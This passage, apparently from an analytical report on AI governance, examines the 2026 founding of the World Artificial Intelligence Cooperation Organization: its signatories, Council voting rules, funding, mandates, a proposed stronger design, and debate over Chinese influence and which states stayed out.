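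The IAEA's fuel bank is a more useful precedent for sharing benefits. The agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a country can buy reactor fuel if its normal supply fails for political reasons. The country must have a full safeguards agreement and be in good standing under it. It receives the fuel but not the enrichment technology, which could also produce material for bombs. An AI organisation could let countries use a powerful model over the internet without giving them its weights. To protect users from a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026, the organisation would need its own copy of the model and its own computers, in a country that had agreed not to interfere.

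## The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization: the first AI treaty body

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the first treaty-based organisation devoted to AI. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, its future headquarters, on 16 July 2026. WAICO is meant to help its members, most of them developing countries, obtain AI technology and coordinate their policies. Unlike the ozone treaty, it has no procedure for imposing limits on its members.

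### From a Chinese proposal to a signed treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows standardisation in China, traces the idea to principles China published in 2023. Two of these were that each state should decide how AI is used on its territory, and that AI should be a global public good under the UN framework. The foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

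The treaty was ready for signature within a year, which is very fast. Some founding members probably had little influence on the text. For example, Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reported that Serbia's government approved a basis for negotiating and concluding the agreement only on 25 June 2026, three weeks before the ceremony.

Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The table follows SESEC's list, which puts Russia in Asia.

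| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
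| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

These 37 states have nearly half the world's land and people, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members in November, so another state may have signed since.

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first country to do so, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, and no second one had become public by early December. It was therefore probably not yet in force, which would mean that WAICO had founding members but did not yet legally exist.

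### Aims and functions

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand international cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI between countries, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists six functions:

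- run a platform that matches supply and demand among member states
- help members build the skills and institutions they need for AI
- "align and coordinate" their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice
- strengthen scientific cooperation and encourage joint work on open-source AI
- promote global governance of AI and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

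The matching platform is the most unusual of these. For example, a health ministry in Zambia might ask for software that reads chest X-rays, and WAICO could connect the ministry with a supplier in China or Brazil.

Three days after the signing, Sun Nan and Zhou Rui of the state news agency Xinhua reported China's three priorities for the organisation in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The first will be training, technical cooperation and joint research for developing countries, the second will be the matching platform and industrial projects, and the third will be support for the UN. The priorities do not include the technical and ethical guidelines that Ma had described as the starting point a year earlier.

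The choice of signatories also suggests that governments mainly expect economic help. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs and Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and digital development, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services.

### The Council and its votes

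WAICO's two organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can apply for membership, subject to the Council's approval. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

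Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of the members must be present, and they must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If everyone present votes, the smallest possible majorities are as follows:

| Members of WAICO | Members who must be present | Votes needed at such a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 |

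With 37 members, 17 states could in theory decide for all of them. China would have one vote and no veto. If all 37 attended and voted, China would need twelve other members to join it in blocking a proposal.

Magliveras worries more about WAICO's early period. WAICO can start work with three members, whereas the Chicago Convention needed 26 ratifications, and nobody knows when the other signatories will follow. Magliveras warns that with three members, a meeting of two could take a decision with a single vote in favour. The other state would have to abstain, since two-thirds of two votes is more than one, but the general concern is sound. The first few members, including China, which has already ratified, will write the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations and set each state's contribution. States that join later could change these rules, but only by consensus or a two-thirds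 majority.

### Who pays

Article 9 allows funding from several sources. Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council adopts, based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for postal services. The UPU has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Each class is worth a set number of units, so a state in a 20-unit class pays twenty times as much as a state in a one-unit class. The Council can also consider how developed a country is and how much it can afford.

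This system spreads the cost more evenly than CERN's, which bases contributions on national income. China's economy is thousands of times larger than Lesotho's, but the gap between UPU classes is far smaller. China would therefore pay a much smaller share of the regular budget than its share of the members' combined income, unless the Council departed from the classes.

WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. The Council must approve each contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore give money to an organisation that helps governments find AI suppliers. Council approval offers some protection against favouritism, but a rule against accepting money from companies that use the platform would offer more. WAICO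 can also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which probably means it can charge for services.

China has made large promises of its own, separate from any WAICO budget. According to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. That is about 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world. Xi also promised AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather warning system. China will decide how to spend the money for these pledges, without a vote by WAICO's other members.

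### How much of each mandate WAICO has

WAICO's mandate on technical standards is weak. It can "align and coordinate" standards, which means bringing existing ones closer together, but Article 3 gives it no power to adopt standards that members must apply. Magliveras's account also includes no equivalent of ICAO's duty to report differences. Some descriptions go further than the agreement. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, which links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, describes harmonising technical standards as one of WAICO's main functions, but harmonised standards can also be voluntary.

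Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but this seems unlikely under the present text. The Council can make decisions that matter to members, above all about their contributions, but a power to change their domestic AI rules would normally need a clear basis in the founding treaty. Chinese officials have also reassured governments on this point. Sun and Zhou describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

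A WAICO guideline could gain legal force indirectly, as the Codex standard for sardines did. A member could write it into national law or require it in public contracts. It might also count as an international standard under WTO law. However, a panel would have to consider whether the Council's right to approve applicants makes WAICO less open than it appears.

The agreement gives WAICO no mandate for scientific assessment. Members may do joint research, but no expert panel will review the evidence for governments. The agreement's reference to the UN's work suggests that members can rely on the UN scientific panel instead. Magliveras imagines the UN panel drafting a legal instrument on AI with WAICO's work as one of its cornerstones, but the panel's mandate does not allow it to draft one.

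WAICO comes closest to the third mandate, the direction of public-interest projects. The Council could set up a subsidiary body for, for example, open speech models in African languages, give it a budget and accept donations for it. But the legal basis is much weaker than CERN's, because the agreement names no programme and sets no minimum budget. Much of WAICO's work may consist of introducing members to one another, who would then negotiate and pay for their own projects.

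### Huang's stronger design

Eight days after the signing, Völkerrechtsblog published Jianyun Huang's argument for a much more powerful organisation of the same name. The table compares Huang's design with the signed text.

| Subject | Huang's design | The signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Binding for high-risk uses, including safety tests, accountability and conformity assessment | Members align and coordinate their own |
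| Compliance | Monitoring, incident reporting, enforcement and settlement of disputes | Not among the listed functions |
| Experts | Standing committees of safety specialists | Subsidiary bodies and working groups, if the Council creates them |
| Joint projects | A computing pool and a facility for evaluating frontier models, each with its own protocol and voting rules | A matching platform, joint research and open-source work |
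| Money for poorer countries | A technology transfer fund paid for by advanced members | No dedicated fund |
| People outside government | An advisory council | Observer status for states and intergovernmental organisations |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Under Huang's proposal, a state licensing a high-risk AI system developed with public money could require the developer to share the technology. The advisory council would give affected communities, AI developers and governments an equal voice. Huang takes this idea from the International Labour Organization, but the equal split goes further than the ILO's own system, which gives each country's government two votes and its employers and workers one each.

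The signed agreement could be the first step in the gradual approach that Huang recommends, because the Council can create new bodies and the members can negotiate another treaty. But the agreement does not require either. It more closely resembles the light organisation that Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommended in 2018, which would start without binding rules.

China gave up inspections and mandatory safety tests to attract members quickly. States that feared inspections, or had no regulator capable of applying the tests, therefore had little reason to refuse the treaty. Huang's version would do more about dangerous AI, but fewer states would probably have signed it in July.

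### A forum for developing countries or a channel for Chinese standards

Supporters present WAICO as a place for countries that others have left out. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, believes WAICO could become a leading international institution. Serbia's government said it joined to share knowledge and take part in joint research.

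The membership partly supports this view. None of the 37 states belongs to the OECD, whose AI principles have influenced many national policies. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which has close links to the OECD. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia take part in both WAICO and the Partnership.

Critics say China designed the organisation to spread its own rules and technology. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, argues that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its leadership. CEIAS also objects to China's idea of cyber sovereignty, under which governments control the digital world largely free of international human rights law. The organisation's four purposes, as listed by Magliveras, refer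 to ethical AI but not to human rights, which are central to the Council of Europe's AI convention.

This worry also appears outside the West. *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin Global, connects WAICO with Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. According to Magliveras, a May 2026 paper from the US-based Carnegie Endowment suggested that China would use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN.

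CEIAS points out that institutions gain influence by training officials, coordinating research and building networks, as well as by making rules. Suppose WAICO trains officials from Zambia's health ministry in Shanghai, then matches the ministry with a Chinese supplier of X-ray software whose data formats and test methods follow Chinese standards. When the ministry later buys more software, it asks for the same formats so that its systems work together, and other suppliers have to adapt. China would have spread its standards without a vote in the Council.

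SESEC compares this pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

Both readings may be right, because a country can gain useful training and software while becoming more dependent on Chinese suppliers. The agreement doesn't require members to buy Chinese products, and Sun and Zhou report that membership doesn't affect cooperation with others. Larger members such as Brazil and Indonesia can also bargain with several suppliers, but Lesotho has fewer choices. The platform's early matches will be better evidence than speeches, particularly if they show how often suppliers from outside China are chosen.

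### Who stayed out

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and all 27 EU countries were not on SESEC's list. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended the conference in Shanghai the day after the signing, which means many governments were interested enough to attend but not to join. They lose little by waiting, since they can apply later.

The American absence was predictable because the United States had already rejected international control of AI and voted against the UN scientific panel. WAICO would control much less than American officials feared, but China's leading role gave them another reason to stay away.

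Magliveras expects the EU never to be interested in WAICO, mainly because it already has its own binding AI Act. That helps explain why the EU doesn't need WAICO, but it is a weaker reason to think its members couldn't join, because the WAICO agreement contains no rules that would conflict with the Act. Only states can become members, but the EU itself could be an observer.

European governments also have the Council of Europe's convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), although Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified it. Georgia has signed both that convention and WAICO's agreement, so at least one government considers them compatible.

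India's absence weakens another interpretation, which Magliveras mentions, that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran signed, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not. India's rivalry with China is a likely reason it did not sign. India also has a large technology industry and less need for a Chinese-led body to help it find suppliers.

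These absences limit what WAICO could do about frontier AI, even if its members wanted stricter rules. China is the only signatory with companies near the frontier, and the American companies that build the most capable models are outside WAICO's reach. Kenya signed WAICO's agreement in July but also supported a separate effort two months later, the Finnish-led call for control of frontier AI.
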